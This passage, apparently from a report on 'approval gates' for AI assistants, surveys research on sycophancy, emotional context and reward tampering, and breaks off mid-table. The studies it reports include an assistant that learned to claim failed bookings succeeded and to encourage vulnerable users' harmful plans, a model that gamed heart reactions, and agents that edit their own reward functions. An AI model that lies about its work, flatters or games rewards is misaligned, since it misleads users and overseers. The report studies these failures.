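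Papadatos and Freedman (2024) report the clearest contrary result in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They asked a model for feedback on poems, told it whether the user liked each poem, and applied best-of-N sampling with two reward models. UltraRM, trained on a mixture of human and AI-generated preferences, made the feedback more sycophantic, while Starling-RM, trained only on AI-generated preferences, made it clearly less sycophantic.

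Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have escaped some human bias, or may have been too small to learn to reward flattery. They somewhat doubt the first explanation because the AI that supplied the preferences was itself sycophantic. The result also doesn't show that Starling-RM is free of the problem, because an assistant trained against it with reinforcement learning was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from.

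They also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the reward model's internal activity indicated sycophancy, which reduced sycophancy with both reward models. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs is the smallest correction that stops their idealised training from increasing sycophancy. Both methods depend on recognising sycophancy, which can be subtle. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models earn rewards without doing what developers intended, distinguishes open agreement from replies that support a user's belief by leaving out the evidence against it. A penalty might catch "Yes, smart thinking!" but miss a careful paragraph that lists only the cases in which people can deduct flights.

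### Training on thumbs-ups from simulated users

The most alarming results come from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, another language model rated its replies as a user might, and training made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

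In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had gone through. In other settings, it learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or steal, to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the risks of harmful things users were considering. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

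At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy-like setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

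The formula for idealised training helps explain this because it applies to each conversation separately. Honest ratings from 98% of users therefore don't protect the other 2% if the model can tell the two groups apart. A model usually has little information about a paid rater, but a user reveals a good deal about herself just by asking for help. A gate that stored the designer's responses to earlier repairs would provide even more information.

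Two obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant began to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original.

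This study shows what ratings can teach a model, but not how often real people give ratings like these. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and the models were small, though the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The booking example is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone being gullible; anyone can approve of a false report they can't check. The designer is in the same position whenever her assistant says it has rechecked her dates.

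### Heart reactions at Meta

Later work at Meta used reactions from real users and found milder effects. Users of the company's chatbot can add a heart, called a "Love" reaction, to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to hearts in training. Each version then answered at least a million user messages.

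| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain in hearts is real but small in absolute terms. About 0.1% of replies originally got a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 28 more hearts for every 100,000 replies. The 16% fall in helpfulness that Han and colleagues report is harder to interpret, because only differences between reward scores have meaning in the Bradley–Terry formula. If their scores are on the formula's scale, a fall of 0.25 means raters would prefer the original assistant's reply about 56% of the time.

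The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks but about the same length. They also included "bye" more often, which is the clearest sign that the model was exploiting the reward. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason, and said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

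The companion apps did the opposite when users tried to leave, but in both cases the behaviour fits what the company was measuring or selling. With an approval gate, the equivalent might be to end every repair with "Glad we've got that sorted!", because users would naturally reply "thanks".

Hearts do carry some information about satisfaction. People who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, and the reward model predicted very well which new versions would get more. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A company could use hearts to help choose a pleasant tone for its tax assistant, but they would be a bad way to teach it tax law.

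Meta's experiment is also better evidence about cause than the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so we can't tell from that update how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, whereas Han and colleagues changed only one weight. Their results also illustrate how rewarding approval can do damage even when the rewards for helpfulness and safety remain, because giving approval more weight reduces the other rewards' influence on which reply scores highest.

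### Rewarding a better mood

Users choose to give a heart, whereas *RLVER* bases its reward on a simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation, scored from 0 to 100. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem and a hidden aim.

Qwen2.5-7B's average score on emotional-support conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models of mid-2025. The share of conversations that ended with the user's mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's casual chat score also rose, from 37.8 to 62.1. Its scores elsewhere changed little, falling from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics and from 70.4 to 68.6 in following instructions, and rising slightly in coding.

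The researchers found no sign that the model was earning its reward just by writing longer replies. It praised the simulated users more and showed more empathy, but still rarely gave advice. Early in training, its advice usually made the users feel worse, but by the end of the most successful run it made them feel better. An emotional reward can evidently teach a model the useful skill of recognizing when people are ready for advice.

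Of the 500 training scenes, 66 involve a user who wants to hear that they were not at fault, and 57 involve a user who wants praise for what they did. Another 132 involve users who want critical analysis or help reflecting on their own behaviour, so indiscriminate flattery would not have worked. But the reward in every scene comes from giving users what they want, and no separate part of it checks whether the user was at fault or deserved the praise.

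The main test also used the same kind of simulated users as the training, so a high score shows that the model learned to please them, but not how real people would react. *EIBench*, described earlier, has the same limitation.

RLVER's comparison of easy and difficult simulated users is also relevant to approval gates. The difficult users revealed less about their feelings and responded well only when a reply met their hidden aim. A model trained with them scored 66.4, compared with 79.2 for one trained with the easy users, and it did worse even when the researchers tested both models on the difficult users. If real training works the same way, a company will get quicker results by learning from people who are easy to please, but their approval is the weakest evidence that a repair was any good.

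*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves on RLVER by changing the standard of good support from turn to turn. For example, it could reward listening at the start of a conversation and advice later. This raised scores on several benchmarks with three AI judges. The paper warns that an adaptive reward can also make a model more persuasive, and recommends watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

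### Do users approve of replies that are bad for them?

All these risks depend on users sometimes approving of the wrong replies, and a study of real conversations suggests that they do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to hand over their moral judgements, or lead them to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and then appeared to send them.

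Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had higher thumbs-up rates than average. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

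Few people rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could rarely see what happened afterwards, and they acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people giving feedback had changed. The study is good evidence that users sometimes give a thumbs-up to a harmful conversation, but weak evidence that training on thumbs-ups caused the harm.

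Some of the users later regretted what they had done. A few who had sent messages written by the AI said things like "it wasn't me". *Position* argues that this kind of delay is a basic problem for training on approval, because users rate the reply immediately and the consequences may not appear for weeks. The designer could give a thumbs-up to "Yes, smart thinking!" within seconds and hear from the tax authority a year later, when nothing would connect the penalty with the reply that caused it. *Position* also cites research by Cheng and others in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on them and less inclined to act for others' benefit.

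People don't necessarily like sycophancy when they think about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' posts about ChatGPT and found that only about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour. One user complained that ChatGPT was less credible as an analytical tool because it accepted corrections whether they were right or wrong. Others valued its support during difficult times. Someone can object to flattery in general and still press thumbs-up when a particular reply makes them feel better, and training would use only the thumbs-up.

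### When approval training goes wrong

Approval is a good reward when people can recognise a good reply and are pleased to get it. If the designer asks for a shorter invoice or a friendlier email to a client, she is the best judge of the result. Her approval becomes a bad reward when she can't tell which answer is right or won't like the right answer, and a tax assistant will often face both problems.

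| What affects the outcome | Approval-seeking is more likely when | In the tax case |
|---|---|---|
| The user's knowledge | She can't check the reply | She can look up a deadline, but may never discover that a deduction was wrong |
| The user's wishes | The accurate reply is disappointing | "You can't deduct that" is unwelcome, while the right deadline is only briefly annoying |
| The model's information | It can tell who is easily satisfied | It has her messages, and perhaps a record of what ended earlier repairs |
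| Other rewards | None of them detects the error | The company could check dates and rules against official sources |
| The original model | It often gives flattering replies already | A model that is sure of the rules has less room to change |
| The strength of training | Approval has a large weight and β is small | A small bonus might affect only the tone |

If the combined reward favours accurate replies, stronger training makes the assistant more accurate, and limiting it would be a mistake. Reducing the weight on approval is useful mainly because it gives the other rewards more influence over what the assistant learns. This works only if those rewards penalise the errors that users miss.

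Before training anything, a company could test this by comparing how often repairs that experts had marked as right or wrong opened the gate. If the wrong repairs opened it as often as the right ones, a bonus for opening it would teach the assistant nothing about accuracy. If they opened it more often, the bonus would teach the assistant to be wrong. An average over all users could hide harm to a small group, such as the 2% of users harmed in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, so the company would also need to look separately at the people who know least about tax and those who are quickest to say thank you.

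## Can a user's emotions change a model's behaviour without training?

A user's emotions can change what a model tells her even if the company never trains on them, usually by making the model less critical. A developer who uses an approval gate only to switch a state avoids teaching the model to flatter. But the model may already be less critical of people who seem upset, and the gate can give it more information about which users are upset.

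The developer's defence still has some merit, since a bad reply affects only the user who gets it. The effects also vary a lot between models, so a company can choose one that resists them. Most models in the studies below date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more resistant.

### Telling a model how someone feels

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* had seven models judge each story's unnamed narrator, then reply to the same story as if the user had written it about herself. In one story, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when judging the narrator. But when the juror was the user and the prompt mentioned that she had been feeling sad, the model said it was understandable to feel "a sense of satisfaction".

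Even with no mention of the user's mood, the models withheld between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the negative judgements they had made about narrators. Telling them the user had been feeling lonely raised the rate by 12.9 percentage points on average. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. Since joy also had an effect, the models may have been reacting partly to any personal detail about the user, not only to signs of vulnerability.

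In a second test, the models responded to unpopular opinions from Reddit. When the prompt described the user as angry, GPT-4o became 63 percentage points more likely to avoid taking a position on opinions it had previously disagreed with, although there were only about 40 of these. The tax designer is more likely to be angry than lonely, and an assistant that avoids taking a position is little use to her when she wants to know whether she can deduct a flight.

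Claude barely changed when the prompt described the user's mood. But when users said in their own messages that they were distressed, the share of negative judgements about their actions that it withheld rose by 16 points. So keeping the detector's reading out of the prompt would not be enough, because the designer can still say she is upset.

Most of the stories and opinions had no agreed right answer, so some of the withheld criticism may have been unfair. The experiment also covered only one reply to each post. It is good evidence that mood changes a model's verdict, but it can't show how often the change leaves someone with a wrong answer.

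### Emotion patterns inside Claude

Anthropic's study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests how this might happen inside a model. For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The result for each emotion was a direction in the model's activations, called an emotion vector.

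The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol for pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. At 8,000 mg, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" vector was more active than at 1,000 mg, even though the user sounded just as cheerful.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a score, much like a chess rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Without steering, scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important.

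The model doesn't simply copy the user's emotion. Across eight test messages, including one that called its last response "completely unhelpful", the model's emotional pattern at the end of the user's message was only weakly related to its pattern just before the reply. The later pattern better predicted the reply's emotional tone. The "loving" vector rose before the reply for all eight messages, whatever the user felt. If the designer wrote an angry message about her deadline, the model would probably represent her anger and then prepare a caring answer.

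People often need a caring answer, but the patterns that produce one can also lead to flattery. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions?* reports that activating the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" made Claude agree with inaccurate statements. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a forum post about the study, suppressing positive emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. If so, a developer can't make an assistant candid just by reducing its warmth, because it would also lose some of its tact.

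Together, these findings make it plausible that the designer's distress activates "loving", which then produces flattery. But the steering experiments added the patterns artificially, so they don't establish that the amount of "loving" in an ordinary conversation is enough to change an answer about tax. The results may also differ between models. *Emotion Vectors* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the study on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and met 9 of 11 criteria for a successful reproduction, but steering did not affect that model's behaviour in the same way.

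None of this is evidence that Claude has feelings, and Sofroniew and colleagues speak only of "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on people's emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the functional comparison. It argues that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors only adjust its output. It also notes that the brain signatures of human emotions vary, while the patterns in Claude are consistent. This dispute matters less for an approval gate, because a model that feels nothing can still tell an upset user what she wants to hear.

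### Does a warmer assistant make more mistakes?

In most versions of the gate, the open state is warmer than the guarded one. That could be a problem, because training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, an Oxford study published in Nature, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, and the models learned to use more empathetic, informal and validating language.

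The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, a large increase but smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's summary. The gap changed when the researchers added something personal to the question.

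| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Training made the model warmer by changing its weights before any of these conversations began. The user's sadness affects the model within a single conversation, without changing its weights. The two effects add up, so a model's earlier training affects how much a sad user is misled. Anger did not significantly change the gap. The designer's anger might therefore make an assistant vaguer about her opinions, as it did with GPT-4o, without making a warm assistant any less accurate about facts.

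The training process itself doesn't seem to cause the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies, the cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which did worse on the knowledge test. A company that relied on those tests would probably miss the problem.

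A gate would usually change the model's instructions, not its weights, so the most relevant result is from a smaller follow-up experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues prompted three of the original models to be warm. The loss of accuracy was weaker and less consistent than after training, but when users stated false beliefs it reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. If a company switched to a separately trained warm model when the gate opened, as ChatGPT has switched models for sensitive conversations, it could expect a loss closer to the one seen after training.

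Opening the gate could therefore make the designer's assistant less reliable just as it starts to volunteer more advice. For example, the designer might write that she is feeling low about the late fee and ask whether she can deduct it, adding that she thinks she can. Her message combines sadness with a possibly false belief, so a warm assistant is poorly suited to answer it.

The repair state may be no safer, because an apology sounds sincere largely through the same empathetic and validating language that Ibrahim and colleagues trained into their models. This is a guess, since they did not test a contrite assistant. Making the assistant cold isn't a reliable fix either, because the distant character in Chawla and Dhiman's experiment sometimes refused to do simple arithmetic.

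A better design would control tone separately from fact-checking. The assistant could become friendlier once the designer accepts a correction and still look up every date it gives her. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, although they don't know whether this training would preserve both warmth and honesty.

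### Can a new instruction reset the relationship?

The developer's defence assumes that switching the state changes how the assistant behaves. It may not in a long conversation, because the earlier messages can influence its replies more than the new instruction does. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) scored replies on a scale from directing the user towards friends, family and professionals to presenting the assistant as the user's only support.

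Chen used prompts to establish either a highly dependent relationship or one with firm boundaries, then replaced the prompt with a generic one and continued both conversations with the same neutral messages. To measure the relationship without affecting it, Chen copied the conversation, added a fixed neutral message, scored the reply and discarded the copy. The two kinds of conversation stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The dependent conversations kept at least 90% of the shift the original prompt produced, and those with boundaries kept 63% to 77%.

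Several controls make the result more convincing:

- The judge models had to recognise dependence in curt replies and its absence in warm ones, so they weren't just scoring warmth.
- Deleting the messages that had disturbed the relationship restored it to its earlier level, whereas leaving them in and waiting did almost nothing.
- Shuffling the messages that established the relationship made no difference to the gap.
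- An emotionally dependent conversation kept its character under a generic prompt even when no special prompt had set it up.

The state had "persisted" only because the model could still read the earlier messages. This fits with Sofroniew and colleagues' work, which did not find a lasting emotional state in neural activity. A sceptic could say that Chen has merely renamed the tendency of language models to continue a conversation in the style in which it began. Chen replies that not everything in the transcript lasts, since the influence of a single assertion faded by about 80% with each turn. But facts about the user and her preferred topics persisted at least as well as the relationship did, so this persistence may not be special to relationships.

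There are bigger reasons for caution. Human raters agreed well about extreme replies but hardly at all about the ones in between, and showing judge models the whole conversation didn't improve their agreement on those. The difference between a guarded tax assistant and an open one probably falls in that middle range. The models tested were also small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and Chen mostly used artificial conversations. Conversations based on real human support sessions produced no dependent state, because the human supporters referred people to others. Chen has also withdrawn an early positive result from short conversations and a claim that the relationship had two stable states.

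If contrition behaves like dependence, the gate's switch could fail to turn it off or on. After twenty messages of apology, the assistant might keep apologising even when the designer switches it to "settled", because the transcript is still full of apologies. After months of friendly conversation, a mistake might switch the assistant to "repair" without changing its behaviour much.

Chen's deletion result suggests changing the transcript as well as the instruction. Deleting the quarrel would also delete the designer's complaint and the correct date, so the developer could instead replace it with a short factual note. The note would record that the return is due on 15 April, that the assistant had wrongly given 30 April, and where it found the right date. The assistant would then have a record of what happened without pages of grovelling to imitate.

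New instructions work well against a related habit, inventing a personal past. When users described a personal experience and asked for a similar one in return, a model invented a past in about 40% of its replies, including pets and a recent breakup. An instruction not to claim a past reduced this to 1%. Without that instruction, an assistant trying to calm the designer might tell her that it once missed a deadline too.

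### What happens when the assistant remembers her?

Memory lets a user's mood affect conversations long after she has forgotten the mood. Many assistants keep a profile of each user and add it to the prompt. An approval gate would need something similar to keep a record of an unresolved mistake from one day to the next.

Giving a model a profile of the user can make it agree when it shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from fictional users, each written to invite unjustified agreement. Each model received the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

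A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to having a profile in the prompt. Long personal conversations raised agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different fictional user. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered it slightly. The user's own profile had about half the effect or less when a long conversation separated it from the question.

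The users' attitude made a larger difference than the profile did. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed most open to it. A user who is annoyed and wants the matter closed conveys a similar unwillingness, though the study was not designed to study emotions.

These figures come from a stress test with invented users, so they don't measure how often ordinary people get bad answers. The effect of memory also varies between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at building the profiles. Information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1.

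Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correcting the user. A tax assistant could keep the designer's filing status and past deadlines in memory, since it needs them to answer her questions. It doesn't need a record that she was furious in March when she asks in June about expenses.

### How models react to repeated rejection

Under an approval gate, an assistant that can't satisfy its user faces repeated disapproval. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) created much the same situation in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave models a task, often a number puzzle with no solution, and rejected every answer for several turns. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration or despair.

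Over eight turns, the average negative-emotion score for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and more than 70% of its conversations contained strong negative emotion (a score of at least 5). Some Gemma replies became strings of capitals and crying emojis. Google's Gemini models also became very self-critical, and Gemini Flash once wrote, "I will not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages". The rate of strong negative emotion was below 1% for the other models, which included Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo.

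This difference seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Soligo and colleagues compared versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo from before and after post-training. The earlier versions had fairly similar tendencies to express distress, but post-training increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo.

A small amount of further training cut the share of Gemma's replies with strong negative emotion from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests. The researchers used 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, each with one calm reply and one frustrated one, to train Gemma to prefer the calm replies. The improvement carried over to other kinds of question and to ruder users, and Gemma's scores in mathematics and reasoning did not fall. Training it only to imitate calm replies failed. Adding reassuring words to the prompt helped, but 10.5% of replies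 still scored 5 or above for negative emotion.

A model's reaction to disapproval depends on how its developers trained it. Before adding a gate, a company can test this reaction by having simulated users reject one correct answer after another. It should measure distress and also whether the model gives in, as Claude 1.3 did in Sharma and colleagues' test, because a model could give in while staying calm.

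When Soligo and colleagues started the retrained model partway through a reply that was already very distressed, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more, and no model they tested recovered consistently. This weakness in the fix matters for an approval gate, which requires the assistant to regain the user's approval within the same conversation. That may be the hardest place for it to recover. Starting a new conversation with a short note of the problem would probably work better.

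They also worried that training might hide distress without removing its cause. When they measured Gemma's activations, the internal signs of negative emotion seemed to have fallen too, but they warned that a more capable model might learn to hide those signs.

### Learning what works within one conversation

An assistant could also learn during a conversation which replies earn approval, which is more worrying than reacting to a mood or a rejection. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. If a certain kind of reply gets a good result, the model may produce more of it, even when the result is a poor measure of what anybody wanted. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

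In the tax case, the designer's approval could change the assistant's behaviour without any training. Suppose the assistant gives the correct date in one line, and the designer stays annoyed. It tries again with a long apology, and she writes, "Thank you, that's better." The transcript now contains one reply that failed and one that worked. When she reports another mistake an hour later, the assistant starts with a long apology and perhaps doesn't mention a second error that would annoy her again.

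This could still happen if the gate's rule were kept out of the prompt, because the assistant would still see from the designer's replies what pleased her. The developer could remove those replies once she had accepted the correction, but this would also remove anything useful she had said about how she likes to receive bad news.

None of the experiments above tests this whole loop. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy*, the user's mood stayed fixed and the model replied once. Soligo and colleagues rejected every answer, so the models had no successful reply to learn from. It is also hard to tell whether a model that softens its criticism is seeking approval or only imitating the way people write to someone who is sad.

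A fairly simple experiment could test whether the assistant learns from users' approval within a conversation or whether the gate merely switches a state, as the developer claims. One group of simulated users would accept only soothing replies, and another only thorough ones. Both groups would then report a new mistake in the same words and tone. If the assistant soothed the first group more, it would have learned from their approval. If it treated both groups alike, the developer's claim would look much stronger.

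### What a warmer assistant does to its users

The assistant's relational state also affects the person whose approval controls it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a steering vector that increased or decreased Llama 3.1 70B's relationship-seeking behaviour. At the high end, the model joked, simulated emotions, talked about itself and showed interest in the user, while at the low end it was cold and formal.

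The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the model at different strengths. The participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one, on scales of 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference with a relationship-seeking model |
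|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

People liked the warmer models more but did not find them more helpful. This preference was strongest at a moderate level of warmth and weaker at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly below that peak, so ordinary assistants may already be close to the most appealing level of warmth.

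The appeal also faded. Participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same month. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also personal.

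Talking to the warm model for a month had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health. It slightly improved their mood straight after conversations, but this benefit also shrank. Letting the model remember earlier conversations had little effect on most of these outcomes. The changes in attachment were modest and mostly self-reported. Because the participants came from the general population, the results may understate the risk to people who are already isolated.

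With an approval gate, the user's approval partly depends on the state it is supposed to control. In the first few days, the designer may approve of a warm assistant because warmth is new and pleasant, though it helps her no more than a formal one would. Later, she may miss that warmth whenever a mistake shuts the gate, which gives her another reason to press "settled" before she is satisfied.

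## What does research on approval-directed agents say about such a design?

An approval-directed agent picks each action by how highly its overseer would rate it, and does not plan to produce approval later. AI safety researchers proposed such agents as a way to keep very capable systems under human control. Despite the similar name, an approval-directed agent differs from the approval gate because it considers what someone would think of a reply before sending it, while the gate responds to approval that comes after the assistant's reply and partly because of it.

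### Ratings instead of goals

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually doesn't rate anything, because Arthur only predicts what he would say. Arthur can therefore predict how Hugh would rate an action if he spent hours on a small decision and could draw on assistants, powerful computers or hindsight.

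The ratings replace a goal. If the designer told her assistant to minimise her tax bill, she would have to rule out in advance everything she didn't want it to do, such as inventing expenses. Under approval-direction, she would only have to disapprove of inventing expenses when the assistant considered it. Christiano thinks approval is easier to define than a goal, since judging outcomes properly could mean evaluating the whole future, which is a much bigger job than judging one action.

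Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail more gently than agents that pursue a goal of their own. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, does sloppy work and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from the people who might fix it. Christiano makes an exception for an overseer who deliberately approves of concealing a mistake, but a tired tax client might approve of it by accident.

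The overseer still has to rate actions sensibly. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh should have marked down risky behaviour, or rated a wrong decision to cross far below needless caution. An assistant that is 97% sure of a deadline similarly has to choose between stating it and looking it up. The designer ought to rate an unchecked date badly even if it turns out to be right, but an approval gate can't record that rating because it registers only whether the user accepted the answer.

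In a later essay on the website Arbital, Christiano uses the term "act-based agents" for a wider group of systems that follow the user's short-term preferences about what to do. Some take the action the user would most approve of, some the action the user would tell them to take, and some the action the user would prefer. He hopes that even a rough understanding of people would be enough to make these agents safe. A system that misjudges what its user wants should still work out that she doesn't want it to kill or manipulate her, and that it should ask when unsure. She could then correct its other mistakes.

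The version of approval-direction that learns from examples is closest to an approval gate. Hugh sometimes rates an action after the fact, and Arthur picks the action he predicts will get the highest rating. Christiano says Arthur would not try to manipulate these ratings, but notes that Arthur's predictions depend on his own actions, because those actions affect what Hugh later enters. Christiano wouldn't use this version where the stakes were high. A company that trained an assistant on a log of "settled" presses would be building something like this version, but without the hours of imagined reflection.

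### When does the human judge the plan?

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, drew a distinction in 2018 that helps explain why the timing of approval matters. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, restated it in 2026 as one trick applied twice.

If an agent tries to get the highest possible score from a scoring program, its best plan may be to edit the program so that it always gives a high score. The developer can prevent this by having the agent evaluate each plan with the scoring program as it is now. Editing the program achieves nothing that the current program gives points for, so that plan gets a low score.

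The second application replaces the program with a person. An agent that maximises a person's later evaluation can gain by deceiving or manipulating her into giving it a high score. If she instead judges the agent's plans by her current preferences, a plan to manipulate her fails because she doesn't want to be manipulated.

Suppose someone asked the designer beforehand whether her assistant should hide a second mistake to cheer her up. She would say no. If the assistant hid the mistake anyway, she might feel better and press "settled". An approval-directed agent would follow her earlier answer, but an approval gate would open because she pressed "settled".

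Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the scoring-program case mathematically. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards,

R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. If the agent can change Θ_t, it may be able to raise its reward without doing its job. The alternative is to maximise the sum of

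R(S_t; Θ_k)

where k is the moment at which the agent makes its decision. It then judges the whole future by the reward function it has now.

One example uses a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favours rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

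| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
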